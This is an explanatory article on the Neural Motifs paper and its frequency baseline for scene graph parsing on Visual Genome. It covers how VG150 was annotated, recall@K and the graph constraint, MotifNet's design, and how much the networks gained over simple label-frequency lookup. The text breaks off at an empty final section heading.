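# Neural Motifs and the Frequency Baseline in Scene Graph Parsing

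## Scene graphs, Visual Genome and how predictions are scored

Scene graph parsing is a computer vision task in which a program turns a photograph into a graph of the objects in it and the relations between them, such as a woman riding a motorcycle. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2018) found that a lookup table could match or beat the trained neural networks of the time on Visual Genome, the main dataset for the task. Given the labels of two objects, the table returns the relation that most often joined those labels in the training data, without using the image.

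How much that result reflects the networks rather than the test depends on how people labelled the images and what counts as a correct answer.

### What a scene graph is

Zellers and colleagues define a scene graph as a set of bounding boxes (rectangles, each given by four numbers), a class label for each box, and a set of relations between the boxes. A relation runs from one box, the head, to another, the tail, and has a label such as "on", "has" or "riding", which many papers call a predicate. Head, relation and tail together form a triplet. The paper's opening example is a photograph of a man and a woman with a motorcycle, in which the relation from woman to motorcycle is labelled "riding" and the one from man to shirt is labelled "has". Pairs with no relation get a background label, so a parser has to assign a label to every ordered pair of boxes, which for twelve boxes means 12 × 11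 = 132 pairs.

A list of the objects in an image leaves out most of how they relate to each other. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing*, point out that even a perfect object detector would return much the same output for a man feeding a horse and a man standing by one. The direction of a relationship also matters, since a dog chasing a man is a different scene from a man chasing a dog.

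Researchers wanted such graphs mostly for use in other tasks, such as writing captions, answering questions about images, and retrieving images by how the things in them relate as well as which things are there. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example question "What vehicle is the person riding?" A system that has the triplets man–riding–carriage and horse–pulling–carriage can answer that it is a horse-drawn carriage. But as Xu and colleagues noted, the early systems that used scene graphs took them from human annotators, synthetic images or text. Producing a graph from an ordinary photograph was still an open problem. It is less clear whether parsed graphs have since been worth the effort. *Fine-Grained is Too Coarse* (Neau, Santos and colleagues, 2023) still described their use in downstream tasks as limited.

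### Visual Genome and VG150

Visual Genome consists of 108,249 photographs from Flickr. More than 33,000 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, annotated them over six months. Krishna and colleagues had found that people who annotate graphs directly choose easy, common relations, such as a man wearing a shirt, and neglect what stands out in the picture. So they asked workers to write descriptions first. One worker drew three boxes on an image and wrote a phrase about each region. The image then passed from worker to worker, each instructed to write something new, until it had 50 descriptions. Software rejected phrases too similar to earlier ones for the same image or to the hundred most common phrases in the dataset.

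Workers then turned the text into graphs. Given "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", a worker would draw boxes around the woman, the shorts and the man, and add the relations woman–in–shorts and woman–behind–man. An annotation stayed in the dataset if at least two of three checkers judged it factually correct. The average image has 21 objects and 18 relations.

This procedure checks the recorded relations but doesn't add missing ones. A relation enters the graph only if someone mentioned it, and the rules against repetition discouraged people from stating the obvious. Xu and colleagues found a relation label on only 1.6% of the possible object pairs. An unlabelled pair can have no relation or one that nobody wrote down, and the data don't show which. Even a labelled pair is usually missing some relations. *ReLIC-SGG* (2026) gives the example of a person who is on a skateboard, standing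 on it and supported by it, where the annotation may contain only one of these three relations.

The workers could also use any words they liked, and Neau (2026), in *RelateAnything*, counts 36,549 distinct relation strings. Xu and colleagues reduced these to a set that a classifier could learn. They first cleaned the boxes, on average correcting 22 boxes or names per image, deleting 7.4 boxes and merging 5.4 duplicates. Then they kept the 150 most frequent object classes and the 50 most frequent relation classes, and split the images into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Zellers and colleagues used the published version of this dataset, called VG150, with the same splits, and held back 5,000 training images for development. The VG150 vocabulary is still standard. Neau reports that in 2026 the field trains and tests on these 50 relations or on the 56 of a later dataset.

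Selecting classes by frequency alone removed most of the relations from the graphs. In Xu and colleagues' data, the average fell from about 22 relations per image to 6.2. Neau and colleagues, with slightly different preprocessing, measured a fall from 19.02 to 6.98 and found that more than 28% of the images in VG150 have only one relation. The selection also left some synonyms in place. "Wearing" and "wears" are separate classes, and Zellers and colleagues list confusion between them among their model's common failures.

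### The three test settings

Xu and colleagues tested their model in three settings that differ in how much of the answer the model receives in advance. Zellers and colleagues used the same settings.

| Setting | The model receives | The model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate classification | image, boxes, object labels | relations |
| Scene graph classification | image, boxes | object labels, relations |
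| Scene graph detection | image | boxes, object labels, relations |

Predicate classification tests only the choice of relation. The model is given the true object labels, which are all that a lookup table needs. Scene graph detection is the realistic setting and the strictest, because a triplet counts only if both labels and the relation are right and both predicted boxes sufficiently overlap the annotated ones. The usual threshold is an intersection-over-union of 0.5, meaning the area shared by a predicted box and its annotated box must be at least half of the total area they cover. Missing one object can therefore make the model miss several relations. In an example from Zellers and colleagues, the detector failed to find a house, so the model missed five annotated relations.

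### Recall@K

All three settings use the same score, recall@K (R@K). The model ranks its triplets by confidence, the evaluator keeps the top K for each image, and recall is the share of the annotated triplets found among them. Lorenz, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics*, write it as

R@K = |G ∩ X_K| / |G|

where G is the set of annotated triplets and X_K the model's K most confident ones, once the evaluator has matched predicted boxes to annotated boxes.

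Suppose the motorcycle photograph had five annotated triplets: woman–riding–motorcycle, woman–wearing–helmet, man–has–shirt, wheel–on–motorcycle and man–near–motorcycle. If three of them are in the model's top 20, R@20 is 3/5, or 60%. The other 17 guesses do not affect the score, whether they are right or wrong. If a fourth, man–near–motorcycle, is at rank 34, R@50 is 80%. The score for the whole dataset is the average over images, so an image with a single annotated triplet, which can only score 0 or 100%, counts as much as an image with twenty.

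Recall@K ignores wrong guesses, which makes sense because the annotations are incomplete. *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors* (Lu, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) introduced recall@K for this task and rejected mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, as too pessimistic. Mean average precision penalizes false positives. If a model outputs person–taller than–person, it may well be right, but the prediction counts as an error if no annotator wrote it down. Recall can be computed from known true relationships alone, which suits Visual Genome because it doesn't record which relationships are false.

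Recall at K does not penalize a model for false predictions among its K guesses. It also gives no credit for a true statement in words the annotator did not pick. For example, woman–on–motorcycle earns nothing where the annotation has "riding". Neau argues that recall on such data rewards agreement with the corpus and not with the image. Matching the annotators' habits is a good strategy under this score, and those habits can be counted. On a smaller dataset of their own, Lu and colleagues put random guessing at an R@100 of 0.014%, which almost any system could beat. The later frequency baseline is much harder to beat.

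### The graph constraint

Zellers and colleagues followed earlier work in allowing a model only one relation per ordered pair of boxes. This rule, called the graph constraint, matters because without it a model could submit both "on" and "riding" for the woman and the motorcycle and get credit whichever one was the labeled relation.

The effect of removing the constraint depends on the setting. Zellers and colleagues re-implemented the model of Xu and colleagues with a better detector, called the result Message Passing+, and scored it with and without the constraint. In predicate classification, removing the constraint raised R@50 from 59.3% to 75.2% and R@100 from 61.3% to 83.6%. In scene graph detection, R@50 rose only from 20.7% to 22.0%, presumably because the main limit there is undetected objects, which extra guesses about a relation can't recover.

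The constraint also means that the cutoff K often has no effect. Zellers and colleagues counted fewer than 50 candidate relations in 51% of images, and fewer than 100 in 78%. When there are fewer than K candidates, all of them are counted regardless of rank, and the score depends only on whether the model's single label for each pair matches the annotator's. The model cannot recover every annotation, because about 5% of the annotated edges carry more than one label and it may give only one.

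Papers did not always make clear which rule they used, and the difference is big enough to reverse a comparison. Associative Embedding, a competing system, had published results without the constraint. Its R@50 in predicate classification was 68.0%, but it fell to about 54% when Zellers and colleagues rescored the system's saved predictions with the constraint.

Researchers still report both versions. *Coupled Scene Graph Anticipation* (Zeno, Sisodia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting relations in future video frames, identifies a further problem with the constrained one. Its evaluator keeps the top relation from each group of relations for a pair. If a model gives high scores to both "sitting on" and "standing on" for the same person and chair, the evaluator discards the weaker label before scoring, so the score doesn't reflect the contradiction. When the researchers trained a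 model with a penalty on such contradictions, the rate at which its two top labels in a group excluded each other fell from 45.92% to 4.07%. Constrained R@20, which doesn't measure that improvement, fell from 42.21% to 35.18%.

### Message passing, the approach before the paper

The leading design in 2017 ran an object detector first, then networks that passed messages between objects and relations. Xu and colleagues built the best-known version, which the survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) describes as a milestone. They argued that scoring each pair of objects in isolation discards context. For example, a horse on a grass field makes both a person and the relation "riding" more likely.

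The system starts with a network that proposes boxes. It extracts visual features from each box and, for each ordered pair, from the region that covers both boxes. Every object and every pair then has its own hidden state, a vector that a gated recurrent unit (a small recurrent network) updates in rounds. In each round an object receives a message pooled from all the pairs it belongs to, and a pair receives one from its two objects:

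mᵢⱼ = σ(w₁·[hᵢ, hᵢⱼ]) hᵢ + σ(w₂·[hⱼ, hᵢⱼ]) hⱼ

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the states of the head and the tail, hᵢⱼ is the state of the pair, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. The function σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of each object's state is passed on. After the last round, classifiers predict the object labels and relations from the final states.

Message passing improved predicate classification, where the model reached an R@100 of 53.1%, against 35.0% for a model that treated each pair separately. The gains were largest for less frequent relations. For "sitting on", the correct label was among the top five guesses 50% of the time, up from 32%, while for "on" both models were already above 99%. Two rounds of messages worked best, and Xu and colleagues attributed the worse results with more rounds to noise spreading through the graph. Scores were much lower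 in the harder settings, with R@50 falling from 44.8% in predicate classification to 21.7% in scene graph classification and 3.4% in scene graph detection.

However, the model that treated pairs separately was only the visual half of the system by Lu and colleagues. The other half was a language module that scored a relation using only the words for the two objects, and its training raised the scores of triplets that occurred more often in the data. Xu and colleagues reasonably left this module out because it could be added to either model. But as a result, they did not measure how well the object labels alone could predict relations, without message passing or pixels.

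### The authors

Rowan Zellers, first author on *Neural Motifs*, was at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. Mark Yatskar and Yejin Choi were at both the Allen School and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Sam Thomson was at Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science.

Yatskar had already worked on a related problem. *Situation Recognition* (Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi, 2016) asked a model to name the main activity in an image and the role of everything that takes part. In a picture of a man clipping a sheep in a field, for example, the man is the agent, the shears are the tool, the wool is the item removed, the sheep is its source, and the field is the place. The paper's dataset, imSitu, has about 125,000 images and over 500 activities. Yatskar also co-wrote *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues,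 2017), which studied what models do with the regularities in such data. It found that men filled the role of cook in 33% of imSitu's training images of cooking, but in only 16% of a trained model's predictions.

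## How far object labels alone predict relations

Before building a model, Zellers and colleagues counted labels in Visual Genome's scene graphs to measure how well two objects' labels predict the relation between them without the image. Xu and colleagues had left this out.

### The kinds of relations in the dataset

They sorted the 50 relation classes of VG150 into types.

| Type | Examples | Classes | Share of relations |
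|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | above, behind, under | 15 | 50.0% |
| Possessive | has, part of, wearing | 8 | 40.9% |
| Semantic | carrying, eating, using | 24 | 8.7% |
| Other | for, from, made of | 3 | 0.3% |

Semantic relations, which describe activities, make up nearly half of the relation classes but less than a tenth of the instances, and "using" and "holding" alone account for 32.2% of semantic instances. Parts (arms, tails, wheels) and clothing make up over a third of the objects. Many annotations therefore record facts that hold in almost any photograph, such as a house having windows. Neau and colleagues found that part-whole relations like man–has–head account for 55.1% of occurrences among the 25 most common relations in VG150.

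The type of object largely determines the type of relation. Clothes and parts connect to other things almost only through possessive relations, and furniture and buildings almost only through geometric ones. Nearly all semantic relations have a person as the head. The order of the object labels also helps predict the relation, even when the two objects are the same. When a part is the head, the relation is usually geometric, as in wheel–on–bike, and when it is the tail, the relation is usually possessive, as in bike–has–wheel.

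### Guessing one label from the others

Zellers and colleagues took annotated triplets, hid one element and guessed it from label counts. Given the head and tail labels, the most frequent relation for that pair is right 70% of the time, and the five most frequent include the right one 97% of the time.

Some relations could be guessed correctly without knowing the objects. *VrR-VG* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) reports that "on" makes up 31.9% of all relation labels in VG150, so always answering "on" would be right about a third of the time. Knowing the two objects roughly doubles that accuracy. The 97% figure is a bit less impressive than it sounds, because the 12 most common relations cover 91.55% of the data.

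Relation labels are poor predictors of object labels. For example, "has" fits a man and his nose as well as a bike and its wheel. Head and tail labels help predict each other, but once one of them is known, adding the relation barely improves the guess at the other. Part of this asymmetry probably comes from the vocabulary, which has 150 object classes and only 50 relation classes. Still, Zellers and colleagues used it to argue against message passing, which sends information both ways between objects and relations. They concluded that a parser should predict the object labels first and then use them to predict relations.

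Accuracy stays close to 70% on images outside the training set. Neau took the counts from training images, tested them on 152,535 relations in the VG150 test set, and got 68.4% right. Han, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Image Scene Graph Generation (SGG) Benchmark*, measured 66.23% for a version that also checks whether the boxes overlap. Both figures are averages over individual relations, so common relation classes dominate them. When Neau averaged over relation classes instead, accuracy was only 18.9%, because a table that always predicts the most common relation for a pair of labels hardly ever predicts a rare one.

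Before Neural Motifs (2018), *Weakly-supervised learning of visual relations* (2017) had noted that object categories give a strong prior on the possible relations in the smaller dataset of Lu and colleagues.

### Motifs with several relations

Zellers and colleagues also looked for larger patterns, which they called motifs. They searched for triplets that turn up in the same image more often than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information:

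PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of two triplets, such as elephant–has–trunk and elephant–has–ear, and p(a, b) is how often they occur together. If they were independent, the fraction would be 1 and the logarithm 0. Two triplets became a motif if each occurred at least 50 times in the training set and they were at least 10 times more likely to occur together than apart. The researchers then replaced every instance of the motif with a single symbol and searched again, so that a motif could combine with another triplet or motif to form a larger one. They stopped when a search found no new motifs.

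More than half of the images contain a motif with at least two relations, and some contain motifs with as many as 16. Many motifs are sets of parts, such as an elephant with its head, leg, trunk and ear. Others are repetitions, such as eight flowers in one vase.

A parser may not need the whole motif to get the relations right, because each of the elephant's relations is easy to guess from the labels of the two objects it connects. The motif could help more with identifying the objects, since a trunk and an ear make it more likely that the large grey object is an elephant.

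### Building the frequency baseline

The frequency baseline, FREQ, is a working parser based on the guessing test. Its only training for relations is counting how often each relation occurs for each ordered pair of head and tail labels in the training images. Object pairs without an annotated relation count as "no relation". Dividing each count by the total for its label pair gives Pr(relation | head, tail).

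Suppose the training images contained 1,000 ordered pairs with a man as head and a horse as tail. The counts here are invented:

| Label from man to horse | Invented count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| no relation | 600 | 0.60 |
| riding | 220 | 0.22 |
| on | 80 | 0.08 |
| near | 60 | 0.06 |
| with | 40 | 0.04 |

Including "no relation" in the table makes it possible to estimate both whether annotators are likely to have linked a pair and which relation they wrote. *An Interpretable Model for Scene Graph Generation* (2018) describes a variant that counts only annotated relations. In that variant, "riding" would get 220 out of 400, or 0.55, and a pair that annotators seldom link could score as high as one they nearly always link.

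Given a new photograph, an object detector supplies boxes, labels and a confidence for each label. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), which describes a large Google dataset and applies the same baseline to it, writes out the score of a triplet as a product:

score = Pr(head | image) × Pr(relation | head, tail) × Pr(tail | image)

If the detector is 90% confident of the man and 80% confident of the horse, man–riding–horse scores 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.8 ≈ 0.158. The program scores every ordered pair of objects this way, keeps the best actual relation for each pair and sorts the results. A shirt detected at 90%, with an invented probability of 0.40 for "wearing", would give man–wearing–shirt a score of 0.324 and rank it above man–riding–horse. In predicate classification the true labels come with the image, so the confidences are all 1 and the ranking depends only on the table.

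FREQ+OVERLAP adds a rule that drops any pair of objects whose boxes do not intersect. Zellers and colleagues had noticed that nearly all annotated relations join overlapping boxes, and they calculated that a perfect relation classifier restricted to such pairs would still reach 91% recall. The rule therefore makes the list of candidates much shorter but misses 9% of the annotated relations.

Suppose another photograph shows a man leading a horse, and an annotator has labelled the relation "near". The detector finds a man and a horse with the same confidences as before, so the baseline again produces man–riding–horse with a score of 0.158. If the man is far enough ahead that the two boxes don't overlap, FREQ+OVERLAP returns nothing for the pair, which is also wrong. More data would not correct the riding prediction as long as riding stays more common than leading. Krishna and colleagues give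 the similar example of a man riding a bike and a man falling off one.

The baseline ignores the image only when it predicts relations. The detector uses the image to find the objects, and FREQ+OVERLAP checks whether their boxes intersect. After that, posture, distance and contact have no effect on the predicted relation, so two photographs with the same pair of labels get the same probabilities.

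Many entries in the frequency table rest on very few examples. According to *Learning Visual Commonsense for Robust Scene Graph Generation* (2020), triplets that occur only one to three times in training make up 75.6% of the distinct triplets in the test set but only 14.7% of all triplet occurrences there. The table can therefore be right about most of the data even if it is unreliable for most combinations.

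### Why 70% accuracy is not 70% recall

The 70% figure applies to pairs known to be related, but a parser has to find those pairs among all the others. In predicate classification, Zellers and colleagues measured an R@50 of 59.9% and an R@100 of 64.1% for FREQ.

Of the 132 ordered pairs in an image with 12 objects, perhaps six have an annotation. If the table ranks a correct guess 60th, below unannotated relations involving shirts and windows, the guess does not count toward R@50. The graph constraint lowers recall a little further. Recall is also averaged over images, while the 70% is a share of all relations.

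The overlap rule raised R@20 from 49.4% to 53.6% by removing unlikely pairs that were taking places from true relations in the short list. At R@100, where the list is long enough that places are rarely scarce, the rule lowered recall from 64.1% to 62.2%, presumably because it also removes some true relations between boxes that don't touch.

When the program must also detect the objects, mistakes in the labels add to the other errors. Han and colleagues separated these sources of error on Open Images, scoring FREQ+OVERLAP with a weighted mix of recall and precision. The baseline scored 40.12 with detected objects and 78.94 with the true objects. When they also gave the baseline the related pairs, the score rose to 95.58. So naming the relation is the smallest part of the difficulty on that dataset. But Open Images has only nine relation types, and naming is harder with the 50 in VG150.

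The choice of pairs matters more when the metric penalizes wrong guesses. Open Images has annotations complete enough in places to count false positives, so models can be scored by mean average precision. *The Open Images Dataset V4* reports a score of 8.12% for FREQ+OVERLAP and 14.63% for a network that had the same kind of detector but also used the image to predict relations.

### VrR-VG, a test that filters out the guessable relations

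Liang and colleagues examined VG150 independently and reached a similar conclusion. For example, the relation between a man and a nose is labeled "has" 95.8% of the time. They then trained a very small network, with three fully connected layers, to predict relations from the two object labels and their box coordinates, without any pixels. It reached at least 50% accuracy on more than 37% of VG150's relation classes.

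The 37% figure reflects box coordinates as well as labels, since coordinates can determine a relation such as "above". It is also a share of relation classes. The guessable share of the data is probably higher, because the guessable classes include very common ones like "on".

They used the network as a filter to build a new dataset, VrR-VG. They started with the 1,600 most common object classes and 500 most common relations in Visual Genome, then merged near-duplicate relations by clustering their word vectors, which left 180 relations. They then discarded every relation that the small network predicted with more than 50% accuracy. The remaining 117 relations include "hanging on" and "playing with".

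A fourth test, used to compare the datasets, gives the model the boxes, the object labels and the list of related pairs, so the model only has to name the relations.

| Model | R@50 on VG150 | R@50 on VrR-VG | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 94.6% | 69.8% | 24.8 |
| Message passing | 93.5% | 84.9% | 8.6 |
| MotifNet, the network from *Neural Motifs* | 96.0% | 87.6% | 8.4 |

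The VG150 scores are so high because Zellers and colleagues tested without the graph constraint, allowing several guesses per object pair. With about six related pairs per image, 50 guesses allow roughly eight for each pair, and five are enough to include the right relation 97% of the time.

The gap between MotifNet and the frequency baseline grew from 1.4 points to 17.8 on VrR-VG. Liang and colleagues concluded that frequency counting no longer works on this dataset and that the networks really learn from its images. But much of the baseline's fall was bound to happen, because the baseline doesn't use pixels and the dataset's filter removed the relations that a program can guess without them.

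The larger vocabulary also hurts a lookup table. VG150's 150 object classes form 22,500 possible ordered pairs of labels, and its 413,269 relations average about 18 per pair. VrR-VG has 2.56 million possible pairs but only 203,375 relations, or one for every 13 pairs, so most of the table is empty. A network can apply what it learned about a man and a jacket to a boy and a coat, but a table of counts can't. Some of MotifNet's advantage on VrR-VG may come from this kind of generalization and depend little on the image.

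Scoring the baseline on the unfiltered version, with 1,600 object classes and 180 relations, would separate the two effects. Liang and colleagues had that version, called R-VG, but compared parsing scores only on VG150 and VrR-VG. They used all three datasets to train image features for a question-answering model, whose accuracy was 59.49% with VG150, 63.77% with R-VG and 64.57% with VrR-VG. Most of that gain came from the larger and cleaner vocabulary, before the filter was applied. It is unknown whether the vocabulary also accounts for most of the baseline's fall.

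### Where the regularity comes from

Object labels predict relations partly because of regularities in the world. Men have noses and wear shirts, and Krishna and colleagues note that "drive" occurs only with a person in Visual Genome. Knowing such facts should help a parser on any photograph.

The guesses transfer poorly to other datasets, though they should transfer well if that were the whole explanation. In *SpatialSense*, Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) trained a network to predict nine spatial relations from object names alone. It was right 76.0% of the time when trained and tested on Visual Genome, but only 50.8% when tested on the dataset of Lu and colleagues. It scored 36.1% on their own dataset, SpatialSense, which they had designed to defeat such guesses. The mix of objects differs between datasets, which could account for part of the drop. Neau avoided the transfer problem by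 taking new counts from each dataset's own training images, and still got only 50.9% on PSG, a later dataset with 56 relations. How well object labels predict relations therefore depends a good deal on who collected the annotations and how.

Annotators' habits are the likely reason that object labels predict relations. Yang and colleagues found that "on" makes up 66% of the spatial relations in Visual Genome, and 89.37% of those that involve a table. People describing a picture tend to mention the cup on a table, even when there is also a chair beside it or a dog under it.

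To test the effect of these habits, researchers collected annotations in two ways. Some workers freely proposed true spatial relations. Others had to find a true or false relation that would fool a program guessing from the object names and their positions. A network given only the names then judged whether each relation held. Chance accuracy was 50%, and the network scored 69.2% on the freely chosen relations and 56.4% on the others. The instructions therefore changed how well the names predicted whether a relation held. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the false relations in the free version were randomly generated and may have been easy to reject as implausible.

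Annotators' habits also affect which pairs get a label. Neau's network has a component that learns to predict which pairs annotators linked. Keeping it improved recall on benchmarks built from ordinary annotations, but made the network worse at telling true from false relations on SpatialSense. The "no relation" counts in FREQ contain the same kind of information, so part of the baseline's recall comes from predicting which pairs annotators labeled.

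Near-duplicate labels lower the accuracy of the table's first guess. *Not All Relations are Equal* (2021) points out that where several relations fit a pair, the one in the dataset depends strongly on the annotator. Suppose annotators wrote "wearing" for 60% of man–shirt pairs and "wears" for the other 40%. The table would predict "wearing" every time and be wrong for 40% of the pairs, though both words mean the same. Duplicates therefore can't explain why first-guess accuracy is as high as 70%, but they help explain the jump to 97% with five guesses. They also limit trained networks, because nothing in a photograph shows which word an annotator typed. On such pairs, a network that detects the shirt correctly has no advantage over the table. For this reason, the survey *Scene Graph Generation* calls it unreasonable to expect an exact match on the first guess, which the graph constraint requires.

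## MotifNet and the comparison with the frequency baseline

Zellers and colleagues designed MotifNet to combine the label statistics behind FREQ with information from the image and the surrounding objects. Its gain over the FREQ baseline measures how much those additions help on VG150, provided that nothing else differs between the two models.

### How MotifNet works

MotifNet finds the boxes first, then labels them, then predicts the relations. For an image I, Zellers and colleagues write the probability of a graph G as

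Pr(G | I) = Pr(B | I) × Pr(O | B, I) × Pr(R | B, O, I)

where B is the set of boxes, O their labels and R the relations. This is the chain rule of probability, so it assumes no independence between the parts. The design decision is the order, with relations last, as the label counts had suggested. The message-passing model of Xu and colleagues instead multiplies separate probabilities for the objects and pairs, and relies on rounds of messages to bring them into agreement.

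The boxes come from Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector that proposes regions of the image and classifies each one. For each box, it outputs a feature vector (a list of numbers summarizing the pixels) and a probability for each object label. Zellers and colleagues trained it on Visual Genome's objects, where it reached a mean average precision of only 20.0, compared with 47.7 when the same detector was trained and tested on COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. The later stages therefore start with many doubtful labels.

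Other objects in the image can help resolve an uncertain label, so MotifNet passes all the boxes through a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory vector. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new item to add and how much to output. MotifNet sorts the boxes from left to right by their centers and uses a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the sequence in opposite directions. Joining their outputs gives each box a vector that can carry information from every other box.

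Another LSTM then predicts the labels in the same order, using each box's vector and the label it predicted for the previous box. After predicting "trunk", for example, it can raise the probability of "elephant" for the next box. A second bidirectional LSTM then runs over the labeled boxes and produces a new vector d for each, which MotifNet uses to predict relations.

For a head i and a tail j, MotifNet combines three vectors:

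gᵢⱼ = (W_h dᵢ) ∘ (W_t dⱼ) ∘ fᵢⱼ

The learned matrices W_h and W_t convert the two box vectors to a common length of 4,096 numbers. Because the matrices differ, swapping head and tail changes the result. The vector fᵢⱼ describes the region that covers both boxes and the position of each box in it. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, so a value near zero in any of the three vectors cancels that entry. The probabilities of the relations are then

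Pr(relation | i, j) = softmax(W_r gᵢⱼ + w_{oᵢ,oⱼ})

where W_r is another learned matrix, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total so that they add up to 1. MotifNet applies this formula to each pair separately and never conditions one relation on another. A motif such as an elephant with its trunk and ear can influence the relations only through the vectors of the objects.

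In the released code, Zellers and colleagues train the detector first, then the rest of the network on annotated boxes, and finally refine it on detected boxes. They added the refinement because models that use context did badly at test time if they hadn't been trained on imperfect boxes. In detection, MotifNet treats boxes that don't overlap as unrelated, as FREQ+OVERLAP does.

### The frequency table inside the network

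The last term in the softmax, w_{oᵢ,oⱼ}, is a bias vector that MotifNet learns for each ordered pair of object labels. It has one entry for each relation and one for "no relation", and it doesn't depend on the image. Together, these vectors have the same layout as the FREQ table. If each entry were the logarithm of the corresponding frequency in that table, and the image term W_r g were zero, the softmax would return the table's frequencies.

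When the image term is nonzero, each relation's probability is proportional to its frequency multiplied by e^s, where s is its score from the image term. In the invented man–horse example, the frequencies are 0.22 for "riding", 0.06 for "near" and 0.60 for "no relation". Suppose the man is standing beside the horse and the image term gives +2 to "near", −1 to "riding" and 0 to everything else. After normalization, "near" has a probability of 36% and "riding" 7%, so "near" becomes the most probable relation other than "no relation".

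The network therefore only has to learn corrections to the table. This is efficient, but it also means a MotifNet that had learned nothing useful from the pixels could still match FREQ.

### The results

Zellers and colleagues summarize each model by the mean of six scores, R@50 and R@100 in each of the three settings. All figures are percentages computed under the graph constraint.

| Model | Detection R@50 | Scene graph classification R@50 | Predicate classification R@50 | Mean of six scores |
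|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message Passing, as published | 3.4 | 21.7 | 44.8 | 25.3 |
| Message Passing+ | 20.7 | 34.6 | 59.3 | 39.3 |
| FREQ | 23.5 | 32.4 | 59.9 | 40.2 |
| FREQ+OVERLAP | 26.2 | 32.3 | 60.6 | 40.7 |
| MotifNet without context | 26.2 | 34.8 | 63.7 | 42.4 |
| MotifNet | 27.2 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 43.6 |

MotifNet's mean is 2.9 points above that of FREQ+OVERLAP. A version without context, which uses the detector's object labels and predicts each relation from the two objects' labels and the image features of the pair, achieves 1.7 points of that gain. Zellers and colleagues take this as evidence that the visual features carry information about relations, though some of the 1.7 points may instead come from the network's ability to generalize between similar labels.

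Context adds the other 1.2 points. The order of the boxes hardly matters, since ordering them by size, by detector confidence or at random changed the mean by no more than 0.3 points. The LSTMs apparently use information about which objects are in the image but gain little from their left-to-right order.

MotifNet's lead over the FREQ+OVERLAP baseline varies widely across settings. Averaged over R@50 and R@100, it is about 4.8 points in predicate classification and 3.6 in scene graph classification, but only 0.6 in scene graph detection, the setting closest to real use.

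The detector limits both of them there. Qu, Bideau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Scene Graph Generation from the Perspective of Detector-Conditioned Reachability*, measured this limit on a newer model that also starts from detected objects. The model's top 100 predictions included 53.6% of the annotated triplets for which a detector had found both objects, and 0.3% of the rest. Its overall recall was 32.5%, which implies that the detector missed at least one object in about 40% of the triplets, and naming relations better would not recover those.

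### Where the baseline's lead comes from

The paper's statement that the baseline improved on the state of the art is based on FREQ+OVERLAP's 1.4-point lead over Message Passing+. But Message Passing+ is itself 14.0 points above the published message-passing model. That gain comes from the detector, relation features and settings that Zellers and colleagues supplied. Xu and colleagues had used image features pretrained on COCO and froze the convolutional layers that extract them. Finding more objects can't explain the whole gain, because R@50 also rose by 14.5 points in predicate classification, where the boxes and labels are given.

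The 1.4-point lead is also an average of quite different results. It comes mainly from detection, where the baseline's R@50 is 26.2% against 20.7% for Message Passing+. About half of that gap is due to the overlap rule, since FREQ without the rule scores 23.5%. The baseline leads only slightly in predicate classification, by 60.6% to 59.3%. Message Passing+ leads in scene graph classification, by 34.6% to 32.3%, presumably because messages between objects help it correct labels that the baseline takes unchanged from the detector. The paper's text reports a 6.5-point gain for the baseline in predicate classification, but the scores in its results table give 1.1 points.

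The size of the baseline's lead depends on how well the competing model is built. In an earlier draft by Zellers and colleagues, which used a different detector, Message Passing+ averaged 35.0 across six scores and FREQ+OVERLAP averaged 38.7. The baseline was ahead in all three settings. By the final version, Message Passing+ had gained 4.3 points and the baseline only 2.0, which cut the lead from 3.7 points to 1.4. Further tuning might have eliminated that lead. MotifNet's lead over the baseline was steadier, at 2.7 points in the draft and 2.9 in the final version.

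### Frequency lookup in another model

A cleaner test keeps a model's detected objects and changes only its relation predictions. Zellers and colleagues did this with MSDN, an extension of message passing that also learns from written descriptions of image regions. They took a trained copy from MSDN's developers and replaced all its relation predictions with relation frequencies from MSDN's training images, calling the result MSDN-FREQ.

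| R@50 | MSDN | MSDN-FREQ |
|---|---|---|
| Scene graph detection | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Scene graph classification | 20.9% | 25.8% |
| Predicate classification | 42.3% | 56.0% |

The lookup did better in every setting, and this time a difference in detectors can't explain the gap. MSDN's developers originally published an R@50 of 67.0% for predicate classification, well above the lookup's score. But they acknowledged that their results for the two classification settings were not reproducible, so Zellers and colleagues compared against the best reproducible numbers.

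Zellers and colleagues warned that results from different papers require "extremely cautious interpretation". Research groups had used different versions of Visual Genome and different label sets, and not all of them applied the graph constraint. Neau found that the standard matching code, which goes back to the *Neural Motifs* implementation, can inflate scores because it lets several detections of one object each try to match the same annotation. Allowing only one detection per object lowered a recent model's R@50 by 12.0%.

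In *Graph R-CNN for Scene Graph Generation*, an independent comparison, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran several models on the same detector. The frequency baseline scored below their own network, Graph R-CNN, on every measure. In predicate classification, the baseline's R@50 was 41.8%, against 54.2% for Graph R-CNN and 53.2% for their re-implementation of MSDN.

But Zellers and colleagues had measured 59.9% for FREQ on the same split of the data, and any frequency table given the true labels should score about the same. A likely reason for the gap is that the *Graph R-CNN* paper defines predicate classification as giving the model the objects' locations, and doesn't mention their labels. A table using labels predicted by a detector would score much lower.

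### The Microsoft re-test

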